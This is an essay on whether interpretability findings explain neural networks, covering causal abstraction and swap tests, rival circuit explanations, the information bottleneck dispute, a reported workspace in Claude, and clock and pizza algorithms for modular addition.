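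That connection makes the arithmetic reply useful. Suppose someone asks why the target and the sibling both output 11 for 40 + 30. The agreement could look like luck if we only traced the steps inside each network separately, but not once we know that both networks add correctly and that the sum has only one correct answer. This holds even if the networks use different procedures.

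## Whether the network really has the structure cited

The sibling reply explains the target network's output only if that network represents numbers as points on a circle. But a network consists of weights and activations, and researchers can't directly see a circle or a running total in them. They therefore need to define what it takes for a network to have such a structure, and find a way to test for it.

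### Swapping an intermediate result

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduce their answer in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with the example of a network that adds three numbers, a + b + c. A person doing the sum mentally would probably add a and b, then add c. The network may do the same, with one place holding a + b, another holding c, and later layers adding the two.

This two-step procedure is a *causal abstraction* of the network if it meets two conditions. First, each variable in the procedure must have its own group of neurons, with a rule that translates their activations into a value of the variable. Second, changing those neurons must affect the network's output in the same way that the matching change to the variable affects the procedure's result. The procedure can be far simpler than the network, because many patterns of activation may translate into the same value.

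To test the second condition, researchers use an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching with a predicted result. They run the network on a *base* input while giving one part of it the activations it would have had on a *source* input. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), they proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at the place that supposedly holds a + b.
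2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite that place with the saved activations.
3. Make the same swap in the procedure. The running total becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and c is still 3, so the result is 12.
4. Check whether the network outputs 12.

Without the swap, the network outputs 6. After the swap, it would still output 6 if later layers ignored that place, and 15 if the place held the complete sum. It would output 9 if the place held only a (4 + 2 + 3) or only b (1 + 5 + 3), so one swap isn't enough to distinguish all the possibilities. Geiger and colleagues require the outputs to match for every pair of inputs, which for numbers from 0 to 9 means a million pairs. They also require a similar test of the place that holds c.

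Real networks rarely match every time, so researchers report a score, the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network's output equals the procedure's) / (all swaps in the test)

If 940 out of 1,000 swaps match, the accuracy is 0.94. What counts as a good score depends on the task. If the task has only two possible answers, both equally common, guessing would score about 0.5.

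An older method, probing, trains a small program to read a quantity from a network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the quantity, whereas the swap test requires the swap to change the output. The swap test is informative only because a network can fail it. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge how one sentence bears on another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "some" and "not". One network, based on the language model BERT, got 88 percent right on a hard test, and a simpler one got 46 percent. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the logical procedure used to produce the correct answers, while the simpler network showed no sign of following it.

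In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. The model kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and held only their complete sum by layer 11. Between those layers, the hypothesis that it had added the first two numbers fit better than the hypotheses about other partial sums, but it did not fit every swap. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model holds different quantities for different inputs, so they combined several simple procedures, each covering some of the inputs. They found that the more inputs a combination covered, the less accurate it was.

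One of their results shows that a network can get a perfect score without having the hypothesized structure. The hypothesis that a layer holds the complete sum scored 1 at every layer, including the early ones, where the model had not yet added anything. The part of the layer they swapped was large enough to carry all three numbers, and a network that receives all three numbers from the source will output the source's sum. For the same reason, a part of the network that held a and b separately would pass the test for holding a + b.

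### When almost any procedure fits

A network may encode a quantity in a combination of activations rather than in particular neurons. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations encodes the running total, while their difference encodes something else. Overwriting either neuron would disturb both quantities. Researchers therefore convert the layer into new coordinates, here the sum and the difference, overwrite one coordinate and convert back. They call the conversion an *alignment map*. This one is linear because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. In practice, a computer adjusts the map until as many swaps as possible give the output that the procedure predicts.

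The search can succeed too easily. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any procedure for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, at least for swaps of this kind. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends.
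- Each input leaves a different pattern of activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the steps of the procedure in the right order.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models, though they accept that some can fail.

If every input produces its own pattern in a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the pattern, compute what the procedure would do next, and produce activations that make the later layers output it. The procedure then comes from the map, just as a secret message comes from the key if someone can decode any string of letters as any message of the same length by choosing a suitable key.

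Hilary Putnam raised the same problem in 1988, when he argued that even a rock carries out every simple computation if we may choose freely how to match the rock's physical states with the computation's steps. David Chalmers and others replied that the rock would not have followed the computation if its states had been different. That reply doesn't solve the problem here, because Sutter and colleagues' maps do predict what the network would output if its states were different.

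Their experiments show that such maps can be found in practice. One task was to look at two pairs of items and decide whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the procedure of first comparing the items in each pair fitted the early layers of a small network much better than the third layer. With a flexible map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the test no longer indicated where the network makes the comparison. The flexible map also reached over 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

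The other task used Pythia language models. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed procedure checks the order of the names and then picks one. Only the larger models learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the procedure perfectly with untrained models of every size. An untrained model cannot work out who received something, so the map must have supplied the procedure.

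Linear maps did much better in this respect. On the largest model, they came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The flexible maps also had low accuracy when the test sentences used different names from those in the search. One procedure for the matching task scored no better than guessing, whichever map was used, probably because even the flexible map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher can find it or that the map she finds will work on new inputs.

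### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Rival explanations can have sources other than too much freedom in the map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search for explanations almost exhaustively.

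Méloux and colleagues used both common interpretability strategies. Researchers can start with the network and look for a *circuit*, a part that still gives the right answers after they remove everything else, and then work out what logical step each neuron performs. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Researchers can also start with a procedure and look for places in the network where swaps have the predicted effects. Méloux and colleagues tried only two procedures, but both fitted, and there were 159 ways in total of locating them in the network with a perfect score.

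When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of their networks had exactly one. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations. It is unknown how far these results apply to large language models.

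Not all of these explanations conflict. A network with two independent routes to the right answer contains at least three perfect circuits, namely each route by itself and both together. All three descriptions are true, just as it is true of each marksman in a firing squad that his bullet alone would have killed the prisoner.

Several readings of the same neurons would be more worrying. Suppose two hidden neurons, N1 and N2, each count how many of the two inputs are 1, with activations of 0, 1 or 2. One researcher reads N1 as recording whether at least one input is 1, and N2 as recording whether both are. On this reading, the output is 1 if N1 records yes and N2 records no. A colleague swaps the roles of N1 and N2. Both researchers predict every output correctly on ordinary inputs.

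A swap can decide between the two readings. Suppose the researchers run the network on (0, 0) but overwrite N1 with 1, its activation from a run on (1, 0). On the first researcher's reading, N1 now records that at least one input is 1 and N2 that not both are, so the output should be 1. On her colleague's reading, N2 still records that no input is 1, so the output should be 0. In real cases it may take many swaps to separate two readings, and sometimes no swap will. The swap test did not separate the 159 explanations, which all had perfect scores on it.

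### Which variables to use

A researcher also has to choose which variable to use to describe N1. She could use the count, or only whether the count is at least 1. She can use Hitchcock and Woodward's account to test whether the output depends on a variable, but not to choose the variables. Laura Franklin-Hall argued in 2016 that an interventionist has no good way of choosing them.

One of her examples is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet chip. "The chip was red" seems a better explanation than "the chip was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson chip too. An interventionist may object that the scarlet explanation wrongly implies that no other colour would have worked. But that depends on what the alternatives to scarlet are. If the variable's only values are scarlet and cyan, changing the chip from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking,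 and the explanation passes the interventionist's test. The interventionist could insist that a variable's values cover all possible colours. But a variable with a separate value for every shade would also meet that requirement, and it lets us answer more what-if questions than one with only the values red and not red.

Woodward's suggestion that we can leave out details that make no further difference partly answers her. It allows us to say that the chip was red, but it is less clear that it gives us a reason to prefer this to a more detailed description.

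The problem is more serious for networks than for Franklin-Hall's pigeon. The competing explanations are all true of the pigeon, and the question is which is best. But if the tester can choose variables freely, a procedure can pass a swap test on an untrained language model that plainly doesn't have it. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a network has the procedure unless the choice of variables is limited.

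The simplest limit is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this if there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant quantity linearly. But they cite growing evidence that networks encode some quantities nonlinearly, and linear maps might miss those quantities. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map itself was partly solving it.

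Another approach is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers who used probes argued for years without agreeing on how much extra accuracy should justify a more complicated probe. Méloux and colleagues have a similar doubt about preferring the smallest circuit, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for involving one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give causal reasons for leaving out any component. This would at least show whether the rest of the network is idle or duplicates the circuit's work.

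Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They discuss sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into simpler features. These tools find more or fewer features in the same network depending on their settings, and researchers often treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the real ones. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to biology, where one explanation can include a neuron's firing as a step and another can explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of channels in the cell. Neither level is more real, and which one to use depends on the purpose.

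This is a good answer to Franklin-Hall. Predicting the XOR network's output may require the count, while the yes-or-no variable is enough to tell whether the network detects any input at all. Our choice between true descriptions can depend on what we want to know, but our purpose can't make it true that an untrained model identifies who received something, so we still need a test that excludes false descriptions.

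### The compression that depended on the ruler

A dispute that began in 2017 shows how the choice of variables can affect whether a network seems to have a structure. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby wanted to explain why networks *generalize*, or do well on inputs that were not in their training data. They used the *information bottleneck* theory, according to which a good representation keeps what helps predict the answer and discards the rest of the input. They tracked how much information each layer of some small networks carried during training. In the first phase, they reported, the layers gained information about the correct answer, and in a second, much longer phase, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression made the networks generalize.

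In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiments with different kinds of neurons. In the original networks, a neuron's activation levelled off as it approached −1 or 1. With a common kind of neuron whose activation can grow without limit, the compression phase generally disappeared, and the networks could still generalize. Saxe and colleagues also found networks that compressed but generalized badly.

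How researchers measured information explains much of the compression. The original networks received 4,096 different inputs. If each input produces a different pattern of activations in a layer, the layer carries all 12 bits of information about the input (2¹² = 4,096), and no compression shows up. To get a quantity that could fall, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The top bin runs from about 0.93 to 1. Training pushes many activations towards the ends of the range, where different values, such as 0.95 and 0.99, land in the same bin. The measured information then falls, even though later layers can still respond differently to the two values.

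Saxe and colleagues' networks refute the general claim that good generalization requires a compression phase. But they differ from the original networks, so they don't show that compression played no part in how those generalized. A network may generalize in one way when another is unavailable. To test whether compression helped, someone would have to prevent it in one of the original networks without changing anything else about its training, which is hard to do.

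Later work supported part of the idea. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues showed in 2019 that the binned measure was tracking clustering, not a loss of information. During training, inputs from the same category come to produce similar activations. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues proved in 2023 that limiting the information that layers keep about the input can limit how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Neither result shows that networks in general learn by first fitting the data and then compressing it.

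### A workspace in a language model

A more recent claim about structure has stronger experimental support. According to *global workspace theory*, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, and people are aware of whatever enters a small shared workspace that all the processors can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar has developed in Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic announced the finding that July in *A global workspace in language models*. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

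Gurnee and colleagues start by finding a direction in each layer's activations for every token in the model's vocabulary. On average over a thousand prompts, pushing the activations slightly in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later in the text. At any moment, only a few of these directions are strongly active, and Gurnee and colleagues propose that they make up the workspace.

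They report three structural signatures of a workspace:

- The word directions carry abstract content only in a middle band of layers, from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model.
- The workspace is small. About 25 word directions are active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.
- The weights of later components connect to the word directions more broadly than to other directions, as one would expect if many parts of the model read them.

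These measurements of the model's anatomy don't by themselves show that it uses the word directions as a workspace, any more than a thick bundle of cables shows what signals it carries. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues intervene on the model. They ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the model answers 8. It first has to identify the animal as a spider, though that word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replace the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changes to 6.

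| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | The new answer comes first in 70 percent of cases |
| Replace one concept with another across 16 types of question | The new answer comes first in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Replace only the part of a middle step that lies in the workspace | The answer changes as predicted in 61 percent of 90 questions |
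| Replace only the part outside it | 28 percent, or 6 percent if the workspace part can't change |
| Remove the ten strongest word directions throughout the middle layers | Two-step reasoning largely fails, while simple classification is almost unaffected |

The swaps across different types of question come closest to testing for a shared workspace. The same swap, replacing France with China, makes the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question, so several computations must be reading the same direction. But across all concepts, fewer than half of these swaps worked at normal strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or whether their method misses the directions it uses.

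Swapping the parts inside and outside the workspace separately tests whether any direction that encodes "spider" would have the same effect. Most of the variation in the model's representation of the middle step lies outside the workspace, but swapping that part has much less effect than swapping the part inside. Most of this smaller effect disappears when the researchers stop the swap from changing the workspace.

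They also considered a less interesting explanation of the spider result, that the ant direction might contain some of the direction for "6". In that case, swapping the animal and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. But the animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17 percent of the model's depth.

Another experiment shows that the model doesn't use the workspace for everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

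Sutter and colleagues' objection is weaker here than against an ordinary alignment search, because the word directions are linear and nobody adjusted them to make these swaps succeed. Gurnee and colleagues calculated them once from ordinary text and used them on many tasks. They also checked where the middle band starts without using the word directions. When they gave the model a blend of two country names, activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 percent of the way through the network, they represented one country or the other.

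The interventions support the claim that the model has a small set of representations that many of its computations share, and that it needs them for some kinds of reasoning. It is less clear that this amounts to a global workspace. Global workspace theory describes separate processors that compete to enter the workspace, and loops that carry its contents back to them. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors, and information passes through the model's layers in only one direction. They also compare the model with a list of properties rather than with an explicit causal model whose variables could be swapped individually, so there is no overall score for how well the theory fits.

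Dehaene and Naccache, who both helped develop global workspace theory for the brain, describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The report changed during these discussions, partly in response to their questions. Outsiders can't repeat the swaps on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, but they can try the method on open models.

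### What would settle it for one network

To test the claim that the target network represents numbers as points on a circle, a researcher might search its activations for two coordinates in which the 59 numbers are evenly spaced around a circle. Finding them would be very weak evidence, because if a layer has at least 59 neurons, a linear map can usually arrange 59 activation patterns in any shape, whatever the network does with them.

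She should therefore use the circle to make predictions. Suppose she finds the two coordinates using half of the 3,481 sums. She runs the network on 40 + 30 and turns the point for 40 through the angle that separates 40 from 41, leaving all other coordinates unchanged. If the network uses this circle to add, its output should change from 11 to 12. Turning the point twice as far should give 13, and the same turns should work on the other half of the sums. If the network uses several circles, she has to turn the points on all of them together. There would be no reason to expect a network that had memorised every sum to respond this way to a change in just two of its coordinates.

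She should also run the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If it succeeds there too, the success comes from her map rather than from anything the network learned. Better still, she can try the search on networks whose procedure she already knows. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that a good alignment is necessary but doesn't guarantee that a network follows the proposed procedure. To test their method of comparison, they wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built each procedure into a network and made 100 variants of each. Their method distinguished the six procedures. Researchers can also train a network to have a chosen causal structure, which is the aim of *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).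 If a test finds the wrong procedure in such networks, its result on the target network should not be trusted.

If two descriptions still fit after all this, we can look for a swap for which they predict different results, as the two researchers did with N1 and N2. The target network has so few inputs that this search could settle whether the predictions ever differ. If they match for every intervention, someone who explains by answering what-if questions can use whichever description suits her purpose. For a language model, there may always be untried prompts for which the two descriptions would predict different results.

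## Whether findings about other models explain this one

A researcher who turns the point for 40 and watches the output change learns something about the target network. The man who gave the sibling reply did no such experiment on the target, but attributed to it a procedure he had found in the sibling. For Hitchcock and Woodward, his finding can only be evidence about the target, just as how widely the circuit N1 occurs among animals adds nothing to the explanation of one snail. For Kitcher, the sibling could be part of what makes the explanation good, provided the target follows the same procedure. Both views require finding out whether it does. Several research groups have studied this for modular addition and reached conflicting answers.

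### Adding with a clock

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, that had learned modular addition. Zhong and colleagues call the procedure they found the *clock* algorithm. With a modulus of 12, it adds 10 and 3 as follows:

1. Put each number on a circle, 30 degrees for every hour. The number 10 goes to 300 degrees and 3 goes to 90 degrees.
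2. Add the angles. The total is 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees.
3. Find the number at that angle, which is 1.

The network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. So 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1). Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the summed angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

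For 10 + 3, the first gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees. The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

clock score = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

The answer 1 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbour 2 scores cos 30° = 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. The model outputs the number with the highest score.

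### Adding with a pizza

The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer can do this with *attention*, which determines how much each token contributes when the model processes another. Zhong and colleagues trained a nearly identical network with attention held constant. It also learned the task, but by a different method, which they call the *pizza* algorithm.

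The pizza network averages the two points. The average of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is about (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at 15 degrees, half of the 30 degrees that stand for 1. The midpoint of 0 and 1 and the midpoint of 5 and 8 lie on the same line through the centre, because these pairs also add up to 1. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to it form two opposite slices of the pizza. The network can find the right pair of slices using only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

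The resulting score has an extra factor:

pizza score = |cos(half the angle between a and b)| × clock score

| Sum with modulus 12 | Clock score of the right answer | Pizza score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although they have a different sum, 10, so a method that uses only the midpoint cannot distinguish the two sums. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network therefore uses several circles with the numbers in different orders, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8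 percent of the sums right, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles.

Several results suggested that the two networks worked differently. The pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the pizza network's scores on a single circle, and the clock formula for only 75 percent. Small changes to the first and the second number had almost the same effect on the pizza network, as one would expect if it averages them, but different effects on the clock network. The most telling test left each network with only one circle. Although both had learned the task, the pizza network then failed on all sums whose two numbers differed by certain amounts, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

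This weakens the sibling reply, because the target may use the pizza even if the sibling uses the clock. Zhong and colleagues trained many more networks, with attention set at different points between constant and fully adjustable. Networks with attention closer to constant mostly learned the pizza, and those with attention closer to fully adjustable mostly learned the clock, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came closer to the fully adjustable end. The man who studied the sibling could therefore strengthen his case by checking that the two networks have the same width and the same kind of attention.

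Even then he would be taking a risk. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that got every validation sum right arranged the numbers in clean circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. Zhong and colleagues set a strict standard for a clean circle, so some of the rest may have had distorted ones. But by that standard, a guess that a random network from this collection used a circle would have been wrong more often than right.

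### One algorithm behind both?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about splitting a modular sum into smaller ones. Take 40 + 70 with a modulus of 91, which is 7 × 13. The sum leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, so the answer is one of 5, 12, 19, 26 and so on. It leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 13, which gives a second list of 6, 19, 32 and so on. The answer is 19, the only number below 91 on both lists.

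This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues think that networks do something similar with looser groups of numbers. On a circle of frequency f, the number t sits f × t places from 0. Three circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had frequencies of 3, 17 and 44, and one can work out which numbers are closest to 11 on each of them:

| Frequency | Numbers closest to 11 on the circle |
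|---|---|
| 3 | 31 and 50 |
| 17 | 4 and 18 |
| 44 | 7 and 15 |

In the earlier example of 40 + 30, the right answer is 11. The answers 31 and 50 score almost as well as 11 on the circle of frequency 3, but 31 scores badly on the circle of frequency 17. Across all three circles, the clock scores total 3 for the answer 11 and about 1.9 for the answer 31.

A few circles are enough, according to a theorem in the same paper. If the modulus is 59 and we pick five frequencies at random, there is at least a 90% chance that the right answer scores higher than every wrong one by more than a tenth of the top score. Nine frequencies are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger.

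McCracken and colleagues also intervened on trained networks by replacing their neurons with simple waves fitted to the neurons' activity. Networks without attention still got every test sum right, even those with four layers. The first layer of the transformers behaved the same way, but later layers needed more complicated waves. This is good evidence about those networks because the intervention changed the networks that the claim describes.

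If McCracken and colleagues are right, the man who studied the sibling can again say something about the target, namely that it probably narrows down the answer with several overlapping groups of numbers. But he can't tell from the abstract algorithm which sums would go wrong if he left the target only one circle, because that depends on whether the target uses the clock or the pizza method. So by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, the abstract description explains the target less deeply than a correct account of its particular method would, even though the abstract description is true of more networks.

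Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, and grouped each network's neurons by frequency. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed a disc, with more than 99 percent of their variation in two dimensions, as the pizza algorithm predicts. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which sums made each neuron most active. On a measure where 0 means no difference, transformers with constant attention differed from those with adjustable attention by about 0.02, and both differed from a network without attention by roughly 0.1. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

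In that case, the man would have been wrong about the sibling too, since he had described a clock. But a corrected account of the sibling would be a much better guide to the target.

I don't think the disc settles the matter, because although the two networks prepare similar material in their first layer of neurons, Zhong and colleagues' test with a single circle suggests that they use it differently. A fourth kind of network, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, had activity in the shape of a doughnut's surface. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family because the doughnut can be flattened into the disc. That grouping may be enough for describing what all these networks have in common, but predicting what one of them will do after an intervention still requires knowing which shape it has.

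### What siblings need to share

Two networks can also follow the same algorithm with very different parts. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports experiments in which networks learned modular addition under different learning rules, the procedures that adjust weights during training. The same wave-based computation appeared in small circuits and in circuits spread over nearly the whole network. Circuit size varied a lot with the learning rule but little with the random starting weights. A sibling is thus a reasonable guide to how many neurons the target uses if both were trained with the same rule, but not otherwise.

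Even a nearly exact repetition of the target's training can turn out differently. Small networks trained on arithmetic often memorise their training examples first and only later learn to do new sums, a delay researchers call *grokking*. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes cases where changing the order in which the computer added up numbers during training, or the device the training ran on, could determine whether a network with given starting weights ever learned to do new sums. These changes had no detectable effect on the average success rate over many starting weights.

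Suppose that eight in ten networks succeed under both conditions. A laboratory can rely on that figure when it plans a hundred training runs. But it can infer little from the figure about one finished network, which it still has to test, and the figure doesn't explain why that network succeeded or failed.

### How much language models have in common

With a language model, nobody can run through all the inputs, so a finding from a smaller or older model would save a great deal of work. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify using it. He distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

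- They do the same job.
- They appear at the same stage of training.
- They sit at a similar depth in the model.
- They are connected to other parts in a similar way.
- They occupy similar regions among the model's possible weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these on *attention heads*, the units that carry out attention. He looked for heads that mostly attend to the previous token, checking nine separately trained copies of each of four Pythia models at 16 points during training. The models have between 14 million and 410 million weights. The heads appeared after roughly a thousand training steps in models of every size. The curves showing how this attention developed had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' location was much less regular. In the smallest model, for example, they ended up in the third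 layer in some copies and in the fourth in others.

So a researcher who has found such a head in one copy can say when a similar one probably formed in another, but she still has to look for it. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether they affect the output, so his study doesn't show that they do the same job.

*What, Where, and How* (2026) argues that recurrence across models, which many researchers treat as a single yes-or-no question, should be several questions because the answers differ. In models of computer code, for instance, the ranking by how much is shared between programming languages was the same from model to model, but the amount of sharing was not.

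Comparing features is harder than comparing heads because researchers have to extract features with a tool, usually a sparse autoencoder or a *transcoder*. A transcoder imitates a layer of the network using a larger set of simpler features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders trained from different random starts on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B shared few features. In one transcoder with a million features, only 22,000, about 2 percent, reappeared. Most of the shared features were single neurons, which can be found without a transcoder.

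Failing to find a feature in a second model is weak evidence that that model lacks it, because the tool might also miss the feature if it were run again on the first model.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoid the problem by training one autoencoder on four models at once. The models came from different developers, had about a billion weights each and split text into tokens differently. The shared features accounted for 80.3 percent of the variation in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1 percent for separate autoencoders. Ognev and colleagues could then use one description of each feature for all four models, and could add a new model later without changing the features or their descriptions.

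Since training rewarded the models for using the same features, some of the agreement comes from the method. Ognev and colleagues therefore also had each model select its features independently. The activity of shared features was still 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as that of features matched after separate training. This makes it likely that these models register many of the same things in the text, but it doesn't show that they do the same things with them.

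Differences in design create another difficulty. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares ordinary models with *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parts for each token. A joint set of features accounted for about 87 percent of the variation, but some of the features were specific to one design, considerably more of them to the ordinary models. The paper leaves open whether these design-specific features mean anything.

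### Testing for the same procedure without knowing it

Sun and Toneva take up the sibling question directly. Their method, which distinguished six hand-built procedures, estimates whether two models follow the same procedure even if nobody can say what it is. Its guiding idea is that two procedures are the same if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. It works as follows:

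1. Make a variant of the first model by altering parts that play no role in the task.
2. Check whether the variant's activations are more like the original's than like the second model's. If so, count one point.
3. Do the same with a variant of the second model.
4. Repeat this many times and calculate the average number of points per round.

If the models follow the same procedure, a variant should be about as similar to one as to the other. Each comparison is then like a coin toss and the average is near 1. If they follow different procedures, each variant will resemble its own original and the average will be near 2. Sun and Toneva turn this into a score:

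congruity = 1 − |average points per round − 1|

A congruity score of 1 means that the method can't distinguish the procedures, and a score of 0 means that it always can. Scores in between show partial similarity. Four of the hand-built procedures sorted a list of numbers first, and networks that used different sorting procedures had an average congruity of 0.43. The average was 0.01 when one network used a sorting procedure and the other used one of two procedures that counted instead.

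Sun and Toneva also tried the method on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using the earlier task about Juana and Kristi. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Earlier researchers had found by hand that each family has its own circuit for the task, so the method gave the right result. Sun and Toneva conclude that interpreting a Pythia model with 160 million weights is enough to interpret one with 2.8 billion on this task.

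The conclusion depends on work that researchers had already done on the large model. Sun and Toneva made variants by altering parts outside the circuits known from earlier studies, including the circuit in the model with 2.8 billion weights. They also couldn't explain why a few pairs from different families had unexpectedly high scores. Similar activations also don't guarantee similar responses to intervention.

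Still, the method shows how a finding about a small model could explain a large one. The high score is a fact about the large model. If it is good enough evidence that the large model follows the same procedure as the small one, then the description first worked out for the small model explains the large one too, because it is true of both.

### Toy models

Researchers often choose a stand-in because it is simple, without claiming that it was trained like the target. Physicists call such systems *toy models*, and the Ising model's grid of arrows is the standard example. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* discusses another, by the economist Thomas Schelling. He put two kinds of pieces on a chequerboard and moved each piece until enough of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board became segregated even though his rule didn't require all of a piece's neighbours to match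 it.

No real city works like Schelling's model, which leaves out the cost of housing, the difficulty of moving, and institutional racism. Sullivan reports a common view that the model therefore shows only how segregation could arise, not why any actual city is segregated. Explaining segregation in an actual city requires evidence about that city.

Sullivan writes about machine-learning models as toy models of the world, but the distinction is just as useful when a small network is a toy model of a large one. The network with a circle shows that a transformer *can* add by turning angles. This finding is useful because it gives researchers a method to look for that few people would have thought of, but it doesn't explain how another transformer got a particular sum right.

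A stand-in might not need to resemble its target. Sullivan describes the view that a model represents something if we can draw true conclusions about it from the model, using the right translation key. For example, we can learn as much about a face from a photograph with inverted colours as from a normal one, if we know the colours are inverted. But for neural networks, most of the effort goes into finding the key. It corresponds to the alignment map in causal abstraction, and researchers have to test it on the target.

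In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), Ziming Liu defends toy models against the complaint that a real model may behave like a toy model for entirely different reasons. He suggests connecting the toy model to the real one by a series of small steps, changing one feature at a time. If the behaviour changes at one of these steps, that step shows what the difference between the two models depends on.

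One of Liu's examples is a student project on *diffusion models*, which generate images. The student saw a puzzling effect in a model trained on ordinary photographs, and then a similar one in a tiny network trained on points in a plane. Nobody could tell whether the two effects had the same cause. Liu advised keeping the full-sized network and cutting the training data to ten images, one from each category.

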